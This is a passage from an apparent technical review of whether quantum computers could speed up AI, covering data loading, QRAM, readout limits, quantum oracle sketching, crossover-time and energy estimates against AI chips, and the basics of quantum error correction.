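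Setting the 2ⁿ amplitudes of n qubits to chosen values takes about 2ⁿ gates. For example, two qubits can hold the list 0.1, 0.3, 0.9, 0.3, whose squares add up to 1. A first rotation gives the first qubit a 10% chance of being 0 and a 90% chance of being 1. A second rotation, which acts only where the first qubit is 0, splits the 10% into 1% and 9%. A third, which acts only where the first qubit is 1, splits the 90% into 81% and 9%. Four numbers take three rotations, and each extra qubit roughly doubles the number of rotations. Since each gate has only a few adjustable settings, no circuit could load every possible list with far fewer gates.

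*From Bits to Qubits* (Zhang, Rattew and colleagues, 2026) reviews the known methods for loading 2ⁿ numbers into n qubits. The best one uses about 11/12 × 2ⁿ two-qubit gates, and no method can use fewer than about half of 2ⁿ. The 65 billion weights of the large LLaMA model fit into 36 qubits, but loading them with the best method takes about 63 billion gates. Extra qubits can speed up loading by letting many rotations happen at once, but finishing in about n steps takes roughly as many extra qubits as there are numbers. The data must also be loaded again for every run, because measurement destroys the state and an unknown quantum state cannot be copied.

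Structured data takes fewer gates to load than unstructured data. Loading a list of a billion entries, of which only 1,000 are non-zero, takes around 6,000 gates, ignoring constant factors. A list generated by a short formula can take even fewer, but nobody knows such a formula for the weights of a trained model or for a body of text.

### QRAM

Many quantum algorithms avoid the work of loading data into the quantum computer by assuming quantum random access memory (QRAM), which would leave the data stored as ordinary bits. If four memory cells hold 0, 1, 1 and 0, and the address is an equal superposition of 00, 01, 10 and 11, a single query returns an equal superposition of the four addresses, each paired with the value in its cell.

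Vittorio Giovannetti, Seth Lloyd and Lorenzo Maccone proposed the leading design, the bucket brigade, in 2008. It is a binary tree of routers with the memory cells at the bottom. Each router can wait, send a qubit left or send it right. A memory of eight cells has seven routers on three levels, and a query for cell 101 works as follows:

1. The first address qubit, 1, enters the top router and sets it to "right".
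2. The second, 0, passes through the top router and sets the router below it to "left". The third, 1, follows the path so far and sets a router on the bottom level to "right".
3. Another qubit travels down the path to cell 101, picks up the value and returns.
4. The address qubits leave in reverse order, which puts the routers back into the waiting state. Otherwise the routers would keep a record of the address, and that record would spoil later interference.

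When the query is a superposition of addresses, this happens along many paths at once. The query time grows only with the number of levels, but a memory with N cells needs N − 1 routers. Storing LLaMA's 65 billion weights at one per cell would therefore take about 65 billion routers. If error correction required 100 physical qubits per router, the memory would need at least 6.5 trillion physical qubits.

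The design tolerates noise unusually well because each path uses only one router per level, and faults elsewhere mostly don't affect it. *Error-Corrected QRAM Queries with One-Fault-Tolerant CSWAP Gates* (Xu, Hann and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a model in which a query's error is 72 × n² times the component error rate, for a tree of n levels. By that formula, a 36-level tree could answer a single query with 90% fidelity (closeness to the ideal result) if its components failed about once in a million operations. Today's best two-qubit gates fail about a hundred times as often.

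Experiments are still very small. Shen, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental realization of the bucket-brigade quantum random access memory*, built trees with four and eight one-bit cells on a superconducting chip. Queries to the four-cell memory had an average fidelity of 0.69 for a single address and 0.60 for a superposition of all four. Discarding runs in which a router had visibly failed raised these figures to 0.80 and 0.75. The eight-cell memory used 16 qubits and reached a fidelity of at most 0.60. When the team added errors to one router at a time, errors on the queried path reduced the fidelity quickly, while errors on the most distant branch had almost no effect, as the theory predicts.

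In *QRAM*, Jaques and Rattew (2023) argue that a large QRAM might work and still be pointless. An ordinary memory chip sends its signal through the few switches that lead to one cell. A QRAM's controller has to operate every router at every query, because it cannot determine which addresses are in the superposition without destroying it. If each operation needs a laser pulse, or each router needs a processor to track its errors, then a memory of N cells needs about N pieces of ordinary control hardware, which could run a parallel classical algorithm instead. For example, N simple processors can multiply two lists of N numbers entry by entry in one step and add up the results in about log N more. Jaques and Rattew prove that, under realistic assumptions, this classical alternative removes most of the quantum advantage in matrix arithmetic, including the exponential speedup of HHL, the quantum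 algorithm for linear equations.

The argument does not apply to a passive QRAM, in which a query would travel through the tree without outside control. But errors in such a device could not be actively corrected, so its parts would have to be almost perfect. It would also have to exchange data with the logical qubits of an error-corrected computer. Jaques and Rattew examined the existing proposals and found that each fails at least one such requirement. They consider a scalable passive QRAM that uses few resources unlikely, though nobody has proved it impossible. They also note that small lookup tables built from ordinary quantum gates are useful in chemistry and arithmetic, where they replace more demanding calculations.

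Alexander Dalzell and colleagues proposed a compromise in 2025. A noisy QRAM prepares a state that encodes the whole table, and the quantum computer distils several such states into a cleaner one. It then applies the table to the query by teleportation, which uses a measurement to transfer a state. The measurement's random result leaves the entries in the wrong places, so an ordinary computer works out a table of corrections, loads it into the QRAM and starts another round. The process takes about one round per address qubit. Zhang and colleagues call this the most promising way to connect a noisy QRAM to an error-corrected computer, because the quantum work grows only with a power of log N. But the ordinary computer has to rewrite all N entries in every round. Hardware fast enough to do that could also quickly multiply large sparse matrices by vectors, which is the work the quantum computer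 was meant to take over.

Xu and colleagues try to make the tree more reliable without fully correcting every router. Their scheme encodes qubits in blocks of four, which can recover from the loss of any one qubit if the hardware reports which one it lost. The routers in a valid query also form unbroken paths, so a break in a path reveals an error. In simulations, the protected gate's failure rate falls with the square of the physical error rate. If a whole query improved in the same way, the 36-level tree could tolerate an error rate of about 8 in 100,000 under their illustrative formula, close to what the best hardware achieves. But the tree would still need a router for nearly every cell, and many algorithms make so many queries that 90% fidelity for each would be far too low.

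### Reading out the answer

Because each measurement returns so few bits, a developer who wants all 65 billion weights has to repeat the whole computation many times and count how often each result appears. After M runs, the observed frequency of a result with amplitude a has a typical error of about a/√M. The square root of the frequency gives the amplitude's size, with an error of about 1/(2√M) whatever that size is. The squared errors of d amplitudes add up to about d/(4M), so keeping the overall error below ε takes about d/(4ε²) runs. Finding the signs of the amplitudes requires more measurements, but the total still grows in proportion to d/ε².

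van Apeldoorn, Cornelissen and colleagues (2022), in *Quantum tomography using state-preparation unitaries*, prove that d/ε² is the best possible, apart from constants and logarithmic factors, for someone who receives only copies of the state. Someone who can run the program that produces the state both forwards and backwards needs about d/ε uses of it. Running it backwards matters, since *On Random Purifications of Isometries and Channels* (2026) shows that forward runs alone are essentially no better than copies.

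For LLaMA's 65 billion weights and an error of 1%, this means 6.5 × 10¹⁴ copies, or 6.5 × 10¹² uses of the program. Liu and colleagues' linear-system approach to training takes about 10¹¹ steps for a model of this size under the weaker of its two sets of conditions, leaving out further factors. Repeating it 6.5 × 10¹² times takes about 6.5 × 10²³ steps, more than the 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP of ordinary training. Under the more favourable conditions, the quantum total stays lower, but it grows in proportion to the number of weights, as the computation for ordinary training does, so the exponential speedup is lost.

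Smaller outputs avoid the problem. Estimating a single number, such as the energy of a molecule, to within ε takes about 1/ε² runs, or about 1/ε if the computer can also run the program in reverse. Van Apeldoorn and colleagues show that about 1/ε² copies of the quantum state are also enough to estimate every amplitude to within ε, however long the list is. If only 100 entries in a list of a billion are non-zero, and those are equal in size, each has an amplitude of 0.1, and about 10,000 copies are enough to find them all and estimate each to within 0.01. That precision would be useless for 65 billion weights of similar size, because their amplitudes are about 0.000004.

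Running a trained model also needs little output, but the weights still have to get in.

### Quantum oracle sketching

*Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* (Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues, April 2026) introduced quantum oracle sketching, a new way of loading data that needs no QRAM and never stores the dataset. The quantum computer receives one randomly chosen data item at a time, rotates its own state slightly and discards the item. Together, the rotations approximate an oracle, the component through which a quantum algorithm accesses its data.

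In the simplest case, the data say whether each of N items has some property, with f(x) = 1 if item x has it and f(x) = 0 if not. The oracle should reverse the sign of the amplitude of every item that has the property, as Grover's search does in each round. After M samples x₁, x₂, …, the combined operation is

V = ∏ₜ exp(iπN f(xₜ) |xₜ⟩⟨xₜ| / M) = Σₓ exp(iπN mₓ f(x)) |x⟩⟨x|

The symbol |x⟩⟨x| means that a rotation affects only the amplitude of item x, and mₓ is the fraction of samples that were x. Each sample with f = 1 rotates one amplitude by πN/M. Each item makes up about 1/N of the samples, so mₓ is close to 1/N and the rotations for an item with f = 1 add up to about π, or half a turn, which reverses the amplitude's sign. With N = 4 items and M = 4,000 samples, each rotation is π/1,000. An item appears about 1,000 times, give or take 27, so its total rotation is typically within 3% of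 π.

One use of the oracle with error ε takes about N/ε samples. If an algorithm consults the oracle Q times, each use may contribute an error of only ε/Q and needs fresh samples, so the total is

M ≈ N × Q² / ε

Zhao and colleagues prove that no method of this kind can do better. For a million items, 100 queries and an error of 10%, the formula gives 10¹¹ samples, or 100,000 passes through the data. The method is therefore practical only for algorithms that make few queries.

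The team extended the construction to lists of numbers and sparse matrices and used it to run quantum algorithms for linear equations. To read out the result, the quantum computer measures many copies of the final state in randomly chosen ways. An ordinary computer stores the measurement records, called classical shadows, and uses them to make predictions for any new input with few non-zero entries, without having to recover every weight.

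The main theorem concerns linear systems with N unknowns. A quantum computer whose number of qubits grows only with a power of log N can estimate a property of the solution from N samples, up to logarithmic factors. A classical machine with a memory of size N^c, for any constant c below 1, cannot do so from the same number of samples, however long it computes. Similar theorems cover classifying items into two groups with a linear boundary and principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which data vary most. If the dataset keeps changing while the pattern in it stays the same, the number of samples the memory-limited classical machine needs grows faster than any power of N.

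The proof spreads each useful piece of information over a block of N noisy samples, so a classical machine has to carry what it has learned from one block to the next. A memory of S bits can carry at most S bits across each boundary. This implies that M × S must be at least about N × Q_C, where M is the number of samples the classical machine uses and Q_C is the number of queries a classical algorithm would need. If the classical machine uses as many samples as the quantum computer, N × Q², where Q is the number of quantum queries, it needs at least about Q_C/Q² bits of memory. The quantum computer therefore saves memory only if Q is smaller than the square root of Q_C. Grover's search has only a quadratic speedup, so it saves no memory.

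Zhao and colleagues also estimated the memory saving on real data. The tasks included telling positive from negative film reviews in the Internet Movie Database and analysing which genes are active in individual blood cells. They estimated that fewer than 60 logical qubits would match the performance of classical streaming algorithms, which also discard data as they go, using about 10,000 times as much memory. The saving was about a millionfold compared with classical methods that store the data as sparse matrices. The team predicted the quantum circuits' performance from the mathematical guarantees rather than by simulating them, and allowed every method unlimited time and samples.

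### The value of saving memory

The comparison counts one logical qubit as one stored floating-point number. A million times 60 is 60 million numbers, which take up 240 megabytes at 32 bits each and fit easily on a phone. A logical qubit may require hundreds of physical qubits, each with its own control electronics. At this scale classical memory is far cheaper, and the quantum advantage matters only for data too large to store.

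There is no comparable saving in time. The quantum computer must process about N samples. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a classical machine with enough memory for the data would take a similar number of steps and might finish sooner because its gates are faster. At a million samples a second, a dataset of 10¹⁵ entries would take 32 years to process. Many of the rotations can be done in any order, so parallel hardware might shorten the time considerably, but it would also need more qubits.

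*Unleashing the Advantage of Quantum AI*, a Quantum Frontiers article by a member of the team, says that 300 logical qubits could outperform a classical machine built from every atom in the observable universe, though demonstrating this would take a dataset and a running time on the same scale. The article's more realistic example is the Large Hadron Collider, which produces petabytes of data an hour and keeps perhaps one event in 100,000 because it cannot store the rest. This would suit a method that never stores its data, but to keep up with even one petabyte an hour, the quantum computer would have to take in about 280 million samples a second, assuming one kilobyte per sample.

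The theorems also rely on specially constructed datasets that are hard for classical machines with little memory. Zhao and colleagues reply that any classical method that works on all suitable data must also work on these. That is true, but a company only needs a method that works on its own data, and specialised methods, which the team did not test, might need much less memory.

For AI, the choice of tasks is the largest limitation. A linear classifier draws one flat boundary between two classes, which is far simpler than what a deep network learns. Oracle sketching supplies data to an algorithm but does not solve the training and depth problems that limit quantum neural networks. The same Quantum Frontiers article states that the results do not yet imply any immediate use for large language models.

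### Running it on real hardware

*Practical Considerations for Processing Massive Classical Data via Quantum Oracle Sketching* (Markidis, 2026) examined what the method would require in practice. The quantum state has to survive the whole stream, including any time spent waiting for data, and the computer has to act on new samples while the calculation is running. Today's quantum computers usually accept a finished circuit, run it and return the results. Markidis therefore tested an offline version, in which an ordinary computer collects the samples and compiles them into a circuit beforehand. This gives the same approximate oracle but loses the proven memory advantage, because the ordinary computer has to store the circuit.

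The test data were 32 artificial DNA sequences of 512 bases each, made by randomly mutating four parent sequences. The task was to match each sequence with another from the same parent. In ideal simulations that used the oracle once, 8,192 samples gave 99% accuracy, although the sequences contained 16,288 short segments to sample from, so an application can succeed with a rough oracle. When the oracle was used repeatedly, the error in the measured similarities grew roughly as Q²/M, in line with the theory.

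The circuit results were much less encouraging. For a smaller set of eight sequences, which needed only nine qubits, 1,024 samples produced a circuit about 1.09 million steps deep. Each sample took about 1,000 two-qubit gates because a rotation that affects only one of the 512 amplitudes has to involve all nine qubits. Merging repeated rotations of the same amplitude reduced the depth to between 418,000 and 962,000 steps, depending on the number of oracle uses. The shallowest circuit still had 398,000 two-qubit gates. If one gate in 10,000 failed, that circuit would have about 40 errors per run, so even this tiny example needs error correction or much better circuits.

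### Later proofs of memory advantages

Bouland, Ding and Jain (2026), in *Exponential quantum space advantage in random data streams*, note that the samples in Zhao and colleagues' proof are neither independent nor in a uniformly random order. They prove an exponential memory advantage without that structure, for a stream that lists the values of a random function in random order. The task, Yamakawa and Zhandry's search problem, is to find a word of an error-correcting code whose every symbol passes a random test, and it has no evident practical use. ChatGPT 6 Astra produced the first sketch of the classical part of the proof.

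*Four Ways to Stream* (Voronova, 2026) identifies a limitation that matters more for AI, where a trained model has to answer many questions. Reading an answer from a quantum memory destroys the state that held it. For one matching problem on N bits, about log N qubits can answer one question, but answering m questions after the data have ended takes a number of qubits proportional to m, at least for m up to about √N. If the data keep arriving between questions, the quantum computer can rebuild its state each time and needs only about log N × log m qubits, while a classical computer needs about √N bits. Zhao and colleagues avoid the problem by converting the quantum state into a classical model, which can be read repeatedly, but this works only when the predictions need little of the information in the state.

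Voronova also proves that quantum computers can't save much memory on some tasks. One such task is deciding whether a network of n points contains long loops or loops twice as long, when its links arrive one by one. The answer depends on connections across the whole network, and a quantum computer needs a number of qubits proportional to n even when the links arrive in random order.

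## Whether a quantum computer would finish before AI chips do

A quantum algorithm that needs fewer steps than a classical one still takes longer if each step is slow enough. The crossover point is the problem size, and the running time, beyond which the quantum computer finishes first. For most quantum algorithms proposed for AI, this point is far beyond any calculation an AI company would run.

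### The speed of one operation

Error correction makes quantum gates slow. A superconducting quantum computer checks its physical qubits for errors about once a microsecond, and a gate on logical qubits usually takes many rounds of checking. *The Fast for the Curious* (McArdle, Dalzell and colleagues, 2025) assumes 25 rounds of 1.1 microseconds each, or about 27 microseconds per gate. A logic gate on an ordinary chip switches in well under a nanosecond.

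Some logical gates take longer still. The Toffoli gate, the quantum counterpart of an ordinary AND gate, uses up a magic state, which is a quantum state the machine has to prepare and purify beforehand. Babbush, McClean and colleagues estimate in *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage* (2020) that each Toffoli gate takes about 170 microseconds. Preparing many magic states in parallel could make the gates 10 to 100 times faster, but would need many more qubits.

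Computers that use neutral atoms as qubits are slower. *Architectural mechanisms of a universal fault-tolerant quantum computer* (2025) reports experiments in which one layer of logical operations took 41.9 milliseconds, which the team expects to reduce to about 4 milliseconds with optimisation. One such layer can do the work of hundreds of error-checking rounds, so the team estimates that its methods are only 10 to 20 times slower than a conventional design with one-microsecond rounds. These computers may become much faster. *Fast measurement of neutral atoms with a multi-atom gate* (2026) proposes a way to cut the time for measuring atoms and processing the result from about 1 millisecond to 10 microseconds.

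A logical gate also does much less than a FLOP. *Disentangling Hype from Practicality* (Hoefler, Häner and Troyer, 2023) compares a chip like NVIDIA's A100 with an optimistic quantum computer of the coming decades, which has 10,000 logical qubits and 10-microsecond gates, can operate on all its qubits at once, and can connect any two of them directly. In the design the paper examines, multiplying two 16-bit floating-point numbers takes 200 gate steps, or 2 milliseconds. The quantum computer has enough qubits for 21 such multipliers.

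| | A100-class chip | Assumed quantum computer |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit multiplications per second | 195 trillion | 10,500 |
| Single-bit operations per second | 4,992 trillion | 235,000 |
| Data in or out, gigabits per second | 10,000 | 1 |

The chip multiplies almost 20 billion times as fast, and NVIDIA's Rubin is about 13 times faster again.

### The crossover point for a quadratic speedup

Suppose an ordinary computer has to check N candidates and performs R operations a second. A quantum computer with a quadratic speedup needs only √N checks, but has to make them one after another, at t seconds per operation. If each check is a single operation, the ordinary computer takes N/R seconds and the quantum computer takes √N × t. They tie when

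√N = R × t

One AI chip with R = 10¹⁵ and a quantum computer with t = 10 microseconds tie when √N is 10¹⁰. The list then has 10²⁰ candidates, and both machines need 10⁵ seconds, a little over a day. But useful checks take more than one operation. If each takes 1,000, both machines need 1,000 times as long, which is 10⁸ seconds, or about three years.

An AI company would use many chips, though. With 100,000 chips, R is 10²⁰ and the tie comes after 10¹³ seconds, or about 300,000 years. Adding quantum computers speeds up the search less than adding chips does. If 100 quantum computers split a list, each uses Grover's search on a hundredth of it and finishes in a tenth of the time, while 100 chips finish in a hundredth of the time. Bringing the tie back to three years would take 100,000 quantum computers. Faster gates help more, because the time at the tie is proportional to t². Gates that take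 1 microsecond would make that time 100 times shorter.

Hoefler and colleagues calculated how much work each check could contain if a quantum computer had to catch up with a conventional chip within 10⁶ seconds, or about 12 days. Against a single purpose-built chip made with the A100's technology, a quadratic speedup allows 0.2 of a 16-bit multiplication per check, so even one multiplication is too many. A cubic speedup, which reduces N³ steps to N, allows 45,800 multiplications, and a quartic one allows 2.8 million.

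Babbush and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion with a more general formula. If a quantum algorithm takes M steps where a classical one takes Mᵈ, the time at the tie is

T = t_Q × (S × t_Q / t_C)^(1/(d−1))

Here t_Q and t_C are the times for one quantum and one classical step, and S is the factor by which parallel processors speed up the classical calculation. For a quadratic speedup (d = 2), the exponent is 1, so it does not reduce the effect of the quantum computer's slowness. For a quartic speedup, the exponent is 1/3. The paper's main example is simulated annealing, which looks for a good solution by making random changes to a trial one. For a problem with 512 variables, one step takes 440 milliseconds on the quantum computer and 7 nanoseconds on one ordinary processor.

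| Speedup | One processor | Parallel speedup of 1,000 | Parallel speedup of 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 320 days | 880 years | 880,000 years |
| Cubic | 58 minutes | 1.3 days | 40 days |
| Quartic | 2.9 minutes | 29 minutes | 4.9 hours |

Only the quadratic row describes a known algorithm for this problem. Quartic speedups are rare, and the one that Rattew and colleagues found for neural networks depends on an unusual design with no clear benefit. Much better error correction could make quadratic speedups practical. If Toffoli gates became 1,000 times faster, the 880 years in the table would fall to 7.7 hours, though Babbush and colleagues think gates that fast would probably take a major breakthrough.

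### Crossover points for AI tasks

*Quantum Deep Learning Still Needs a Quantum Leap* (Gundlach, Kukina and colleagues, 2025) applies this reasoning to the calculations AI developers perform. It estimates the quantum computer's disadvantage at a factor of about 10¹³ for the same money. That estimate multiplies three factors, which are 10³ for slower gates, 10² for error correction, and 10⁸ for the greater number of operations a graphics chip performs in parallel per dollar.

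One proposed use of Grover's search is finding the best training settings, such as the size of each update. The team estimates that the search would have to cover about 10²⁴ settings before the quantum computer gained an advantage. The largest such search the team knows of in deep learning tried several hundred.

Matrix multiplication, the main work of training and inference, is no more promising. The usual classical method multiplies two N × N matrices in about N³ steps, and a quantum method takes about N²/ε steps for an error of ε. With a slowdown of 10¹³ and an error of 1%, the quantum method is faster only if N exceeds 10¹⁵. In Llama 3, a language model with 405 billion parameters, the corresponding dimension is about 16,000.

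With an exponential speedup, a quantum computer catches up at much smaller problem sizes. If a classical algorithm takes n steps and a quantum one takes log n, a slowdown of 10¹³ means they finish at the same time at about 5 × 10¹⁴ items. Training sets for language models already contain around 10¹³ tokens, so faster quantum hardware might close this gap. Gundlach and colleagues consider clustering a promising case. Developers use it to find duplicates and select training data, but the quantum method requires a large QRAM and data that fall into well-separated groups.

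The quantum computer that Hoefler and colleagues imagine would also be slow to read data. At 1 gigabit a second, it would need 17 minutes to read the 65 billion weights of the large LLaMA model once, at 16 bits each. The chip would need a tenth of a second. Hoefler and colleagues conclude that quantum computers will be practical for "big compute" problems on small data. Chemistry problems often fit this description, because a short list of atoms and positions can define a very hard calculation. McArdle and colleagues estimate that one calculation of a molecule's lowest energy would take eight hours. Training a language model also requires a great deal of computation, but it involves trillions of tokens and billions of weights.

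### A complete estimate for training

HHL, the quantum algorithm for linear equations, offers an exponential speedup under the right conditions, so the problem size at which it overtakes classical methods might be within reach. *Towards identifying possible fault-tolerant advantage of quantum linear system algorithms* (Tu, Dubynskyi and colleagues, 2025) compares it with the classical conjugate gradient method. It estimates that the two would take equally long, about ten days, on a problem with somewhere between 9 billion and 280 trillion unknowns, with the quantum computer using roughly 100,000 physical qubits. The estimate leaves out loading the data and reading out the result, assumes that a logical cycle takes only 10 nanoseconds, and compares the quantum computer with a single processor performing a billion operations a second. With cycles of 10 microseconds, the quantum computer would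 need almost 30 years instead of ten days.

Wolf and colleagues applied the same model to Liu and colleagues' proposal for training a neural network by solving one large linear system. In their example, the quantum computer replaces 100 training updates of an image-recognition network, each on a batch of 2,048 images. They assumed that only 100 of the weights it returns are non-zero, however large the network is. They made three comparisons, each including more of the necessary work than the last.

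| Comparison | Parameters at the tie | Time at the tie |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum and classical solvers on the same linear system | 10³ | 10⁹ seconds (about 30 years) |
| The same, with loading and readout | 10⁶ | 10¹⁹ seconds (about 300 billion years) |
| The whole quantum procedure and 100 ordinary training updates | 10²¹ | over 10²⁰ seconds (trillions of years) |

The solvers take equally long at only a thousand parameters because the classical one is an inefficient way to train a network. The linear system contains every product of up to three weights, so the classical solver's time grows with the cube of the number of parameters, while ordinary training time grows in proportion to that number. Recovering 100 weights with the proposed readout method also takes about 10¹⁰ runs. By the paper's formulas, each run at the largest size in the table would take centuries.

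The tie disappears if a tenth of the weights are non-zero, as in the pruned networks that Liu and colleagues studied. For the quantum procedure to keep its scaling advantage, the number of non-zero weights must grow more slowly than the fifth root of the network's size. The fifth root of 65 billion is about 145.

There is also a limit that no improvement in quantum hardware could remove. Before the quantum computer can start, an ordinary computer must calculate the gradient, the slope of the error for every weight, because the linear system's coefficients depend on it. For a network with n weights, the costs in FLOP are

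Ordinary training: T × n × (3φB + 2)

One gradient: n × 3φB

T is the number of updates, B is the number of images in a batch, and φ is the FLOP per weight needed to process one image, about 296 for this network. The 3 covers the forward and backward passes, and the 2 covers the update. Since 3φB is about 1.8 million, the 2 is negligible. With T = 100, ordinary training therefore takes about 100 times as much computation as one gradient, so even an infinitely fast quantum computer could make the procedure only about 100 times faster.

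Wolf and colleagues suggest that some network sizes beyond the crossover point might save "a few orders of magnitude" of computing time, but their formulas allow at most two. Replacing more updates at once would raise the limit, but the solver's time in their model grows with the square of T. The true limit may also be lower, because the coefficients also depend on second and higher derivatives, and the estimate leaves out the time needed to compute those.

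Several of the assumptions favour the quantum computer. In the model, the classical processor performs only 10⁹ operations a second, while the 2,048 chips that trained LLaMA together sustained about 3 × 10¹⁷. The T gate, another gate that uses up magic states, is assumed to take 10 nanoseconds, about a hundredth of the time of one round of error checking on today's superconducting machines. Magic states are assumed to require no resources to prepare and to be always ready, although preparing one can take hundreds of rounds. The model also leaves out failed runs.

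Other assumptions favour ordinary training. Wolf and colleagues based their estimate on an older solver because no detailed hardware estimate exists for the one Liu and colleagues proposed. The proposed solver would need about 400,000 times fewer steps in this example, ignoring constant factors. The best readout method theoretically possible would also need about 10,000 times fewer runs than the one they used. With both improvements, the tie would come at around 10¹¹ parameters, after about a thousand years. But replacing the slow classical processor with LLaMA's cluster would push the size back to nearly 10²⁰ parameters, and quantum gates that take 10 microseconds would multiply both the size and the time by another 1,000.

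Wolf and colleagues also assume that neither side uses parallel machines, and say that parallel hardware could cut the crossover times drastically. Only parallel quantum hardware could do this. The crossover time is the quantum computer's running time when the two sides tie, and it barely depends on the size of the network. Faster ordinary chips would therefore leave it almost unchanged and instead raise the number of parameters at which the tie occurs. Separate quantum computers could share the readout runs, but there are 10¹⁰ runs to share.

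### Energy use

The OECD article on quantum technologies and AI suggests that quantum computers could make AI significantly more energy-efficient, but adds that this has yet to be demonstrated at scale. One encouraging precedent is Google's Sycamore processor, which in 2019 used about 100,000 times less energy than a classical computer on a similar problem, according to *Energetics of Fault-Tolerant Spin-Qubit Quantum Computation* (Santos, Nath and colleagues, 2026). However, the problem had no practical use, and Google had chosen it to suit a quantum processor.

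The World Economic Forum (2026) puts the power draw of current superconducting cloud systems at about 25 kilowatts, mostly for refrigeration and supporting equipment. Ten Rubin chips draw about as much, including their share of the data centre's other power use. Parker and Vermeer (2023), in *Estimating the Energy Requirements to Operate a Cryptanalytically Relevant Quantum Computer*, extrapolated from existing refrigerators to about 6 watts per physical qubit. At that rate, a code-breaking machine with 20 million qubits would draw 125 megawatts, enough for 50,000 Rubin chips. Breaking one key of the widely used RSA-2048 standard would take 890 megawatt-hours, which Physics Today's *How much electricity does a quantum computer need?* (2026) compares to the electricity about 85 US households use in a year.

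Future machines might need far less power. Santos and colleagues estimate about 100 kilowatts, or 0.1 watts per qubit, for a million spin qubits, which store information in single electrons on a silicon chip. Their estimate depends on control electronics that work inside the refrigerator and share each control line among 500 electrodes. *Kardashev scale Quantum Computing for Bitcoin Mining* (2026) cites estimates for superconducting machines as low as 1 to 2 milliwatts per qubit under aggressive assumptions. The quantum engineer Olivier Ezratty's rough projections for six companies' designs, each scaled up to 4,000 logical qubits, ranged from under 1 megawatt to over 100 megawatts. Ezratty told *Physics Today* that most vendors do not openly share their power figures.

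A low-power quantum computer can still use more energy than the machine it competes with if it runs for much longer. Santos and colleagues find that a quantum computer starts to save energy at smaller problem sizes than it starts to save time. *Unveiling Energetic Advantage in Superconducting Cat-Qubits Quantum Computation* (2026) reports the same for another type of qubit, counting the energy used by cooling and control electronics. Tu and colleagues, however, expect the energy saving to come later than the time saving.

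These findings are compatible because the first two studies compare quantum computers with supercomputers that draw megawatts, while Tu and colleagues compare theirs with a 50-watt processor. If two machines take the same time, the one that draws less power uses less energy. The calculation by Santos and colleagues also leaves out preparing the input and reading the full output. It compares the quantum Fourier transform, a component of larger quantum algorithms, with a classical method that delivers every number in the result.

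At 100 kilowatts and 10 microseconds per operation, the quantum computer uses one joule per operation. A Rubin chip performs 2.2 × 10¹² FLOP per joule at its 16-bit peak, so the quantum computer has to perform 2.2 × 10¹² times fewer operations to use the same energy. With a quadratic speedup and 1,000 operations per check, as before, it reaches this energy tie after about 700 years. Adding more Rubin chips does not change this, because they finish sooner but use the same total energy. Against 100,000 chips, the energy tie therefore comes long before the time tie of 300,000 years, as Santos and colleagues would predict, but it is still far too late to matter.

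Tu and colleagues' exponential speedup has a closer break-even point, but they estimate that solving a single linear system would take 10¹² to 10¹³ joules. With 10¹² joules, Rubin chips running at peak performance could do about four times the computation used to train the large LLaMA model.

Energy researchers are more concerned about quantum computers adding to electricity demand. In *Energy and physical resource impacts of quantum computing merit greater attention*, McCollum, Bhanja and colleagues expect that several linked machines at one site could draw tens to hundreds of megawatts almost continuously, about as much as one of today's AI data centres. They add that more efficient machines might not reduce total demand, because people tend to use more computing when it gets cheaper.

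## Quantum error correction and the machines of 2026

The algorithms described so far need thousands to trillions of gates, but physical gates on today's larger machines fail about one time in a thousand. Error correction has to close that gap. Since 2024, teams using three kinds of hardware have shown that a logical qubit can become more reliable as it gets larger. These demonstrations used only a few logical qubits at a time, mostly to store information rather than compute with it.

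### Finding errors without reading the data

An ordinary computer can protect a bit by storing three copies and taking a majority vote. Neither step works for a qubit, because copying it is impossible and measuring it destroys the superposition. The simplest quantum code instead spreads one qubit with amplitudes α and β over three physical qubits:

α|000⟩ + β|111⟩

The machine then checks only whether neighbours agree. An extra qubit, the check qubit, interacts with the first and second data qubits and flips once for each that is in state 1. Measuring it gives 0 if the two agree and 1 if they differ. A second check qubit does the same for the second and third data qubits. If an error flips the first data qubit, the state becomes α|100⟩ + β|011⟩. The first check then gives 1 and the second gives 0 for both halves of the superposition. That result identifies the faulty qubit but contains no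 information about α and β, so the superposition survives.

Most real errors are small unwanted rotations, not complete flips. Measuring the check qubit turns such a rotation into either no flip or a full one, so the code only has to handle flips. A flip can be a bit flip, which exchanges 0 and 1, or a phase flip, which changes the sign of β, but the three-qubit code cannot detect phase flips.

The smallest colour code uses seven data qubits to correct both bit flips and phase flips. *Realization of real-time fault-tolerant quantum error correction* (2021) demonstrated it on a ten-qubit ion-trap computer. The checks cover three overlapping groups of four qubits, with one check for bit flips and one for phase flips in each group. Every qubit belongs to a different combination of groups, so the pattern of failed checks identifies any single faulty qubit.

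Checks can give wrong results, so the machine repeats them in every cycle. An ordinary computer runs a decoder, a program that works out the most likely errors from the whole history of checks. The decoder rarely has to repair anything physically, because it can record the flips and reinterpret later measurements, but it has to keep up with the machine. Some decoders are neural networks. In *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026) trained two for Quantinuum's Helios computer. These took 0.2 to 0.5 milliseconds per cycle on one NVIDIA chip, about a tenth of the cycle's length.

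### Code distance and the error threshold

The distance of a code, d, is the smallest number of physical errors that can turn one logical state into another without any check failing. A decoder can correct up to (d − 1)/2 errors, which is one at distance 3, two at distance 5 and three at distance 7. A logical error takes at least one more than that, so its probability falls steeply as the distance grows. But a larger code also has more parts that can fail. The balance between the two effects is approximately

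ε ∝ (p / p_th)^((d+1)/2)

Here ε is the logical error rate, p is the physical error rate, and p_th is the threshold. Enlarging the code makes the logical qubit worse if p is above the threshold, but if p is below it, each increase of the distance by two divides the logical error rate by Λ = p_th / p. Reducing the logical error rate a thousandfold takes ten such steps when p is half the threshold (Λ = 2) and three when p is a tenth of it (Λ = 10). Because the number of physical qubits grows with the square of the distance, somewhat better gates can greatly reduce the number of physical qubits needed.

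Each code has its own threshold. The most widely studied code, the surface code, places qubits on a square grid and checks neighbouring ones together. Simulations in *Fault-tolerant thresholds for quantum error correction with the surface code* (2013) put its threshold between 0.5% and 1.1% per gate, depending on assumptions about the hardware.

### T gates and magic states

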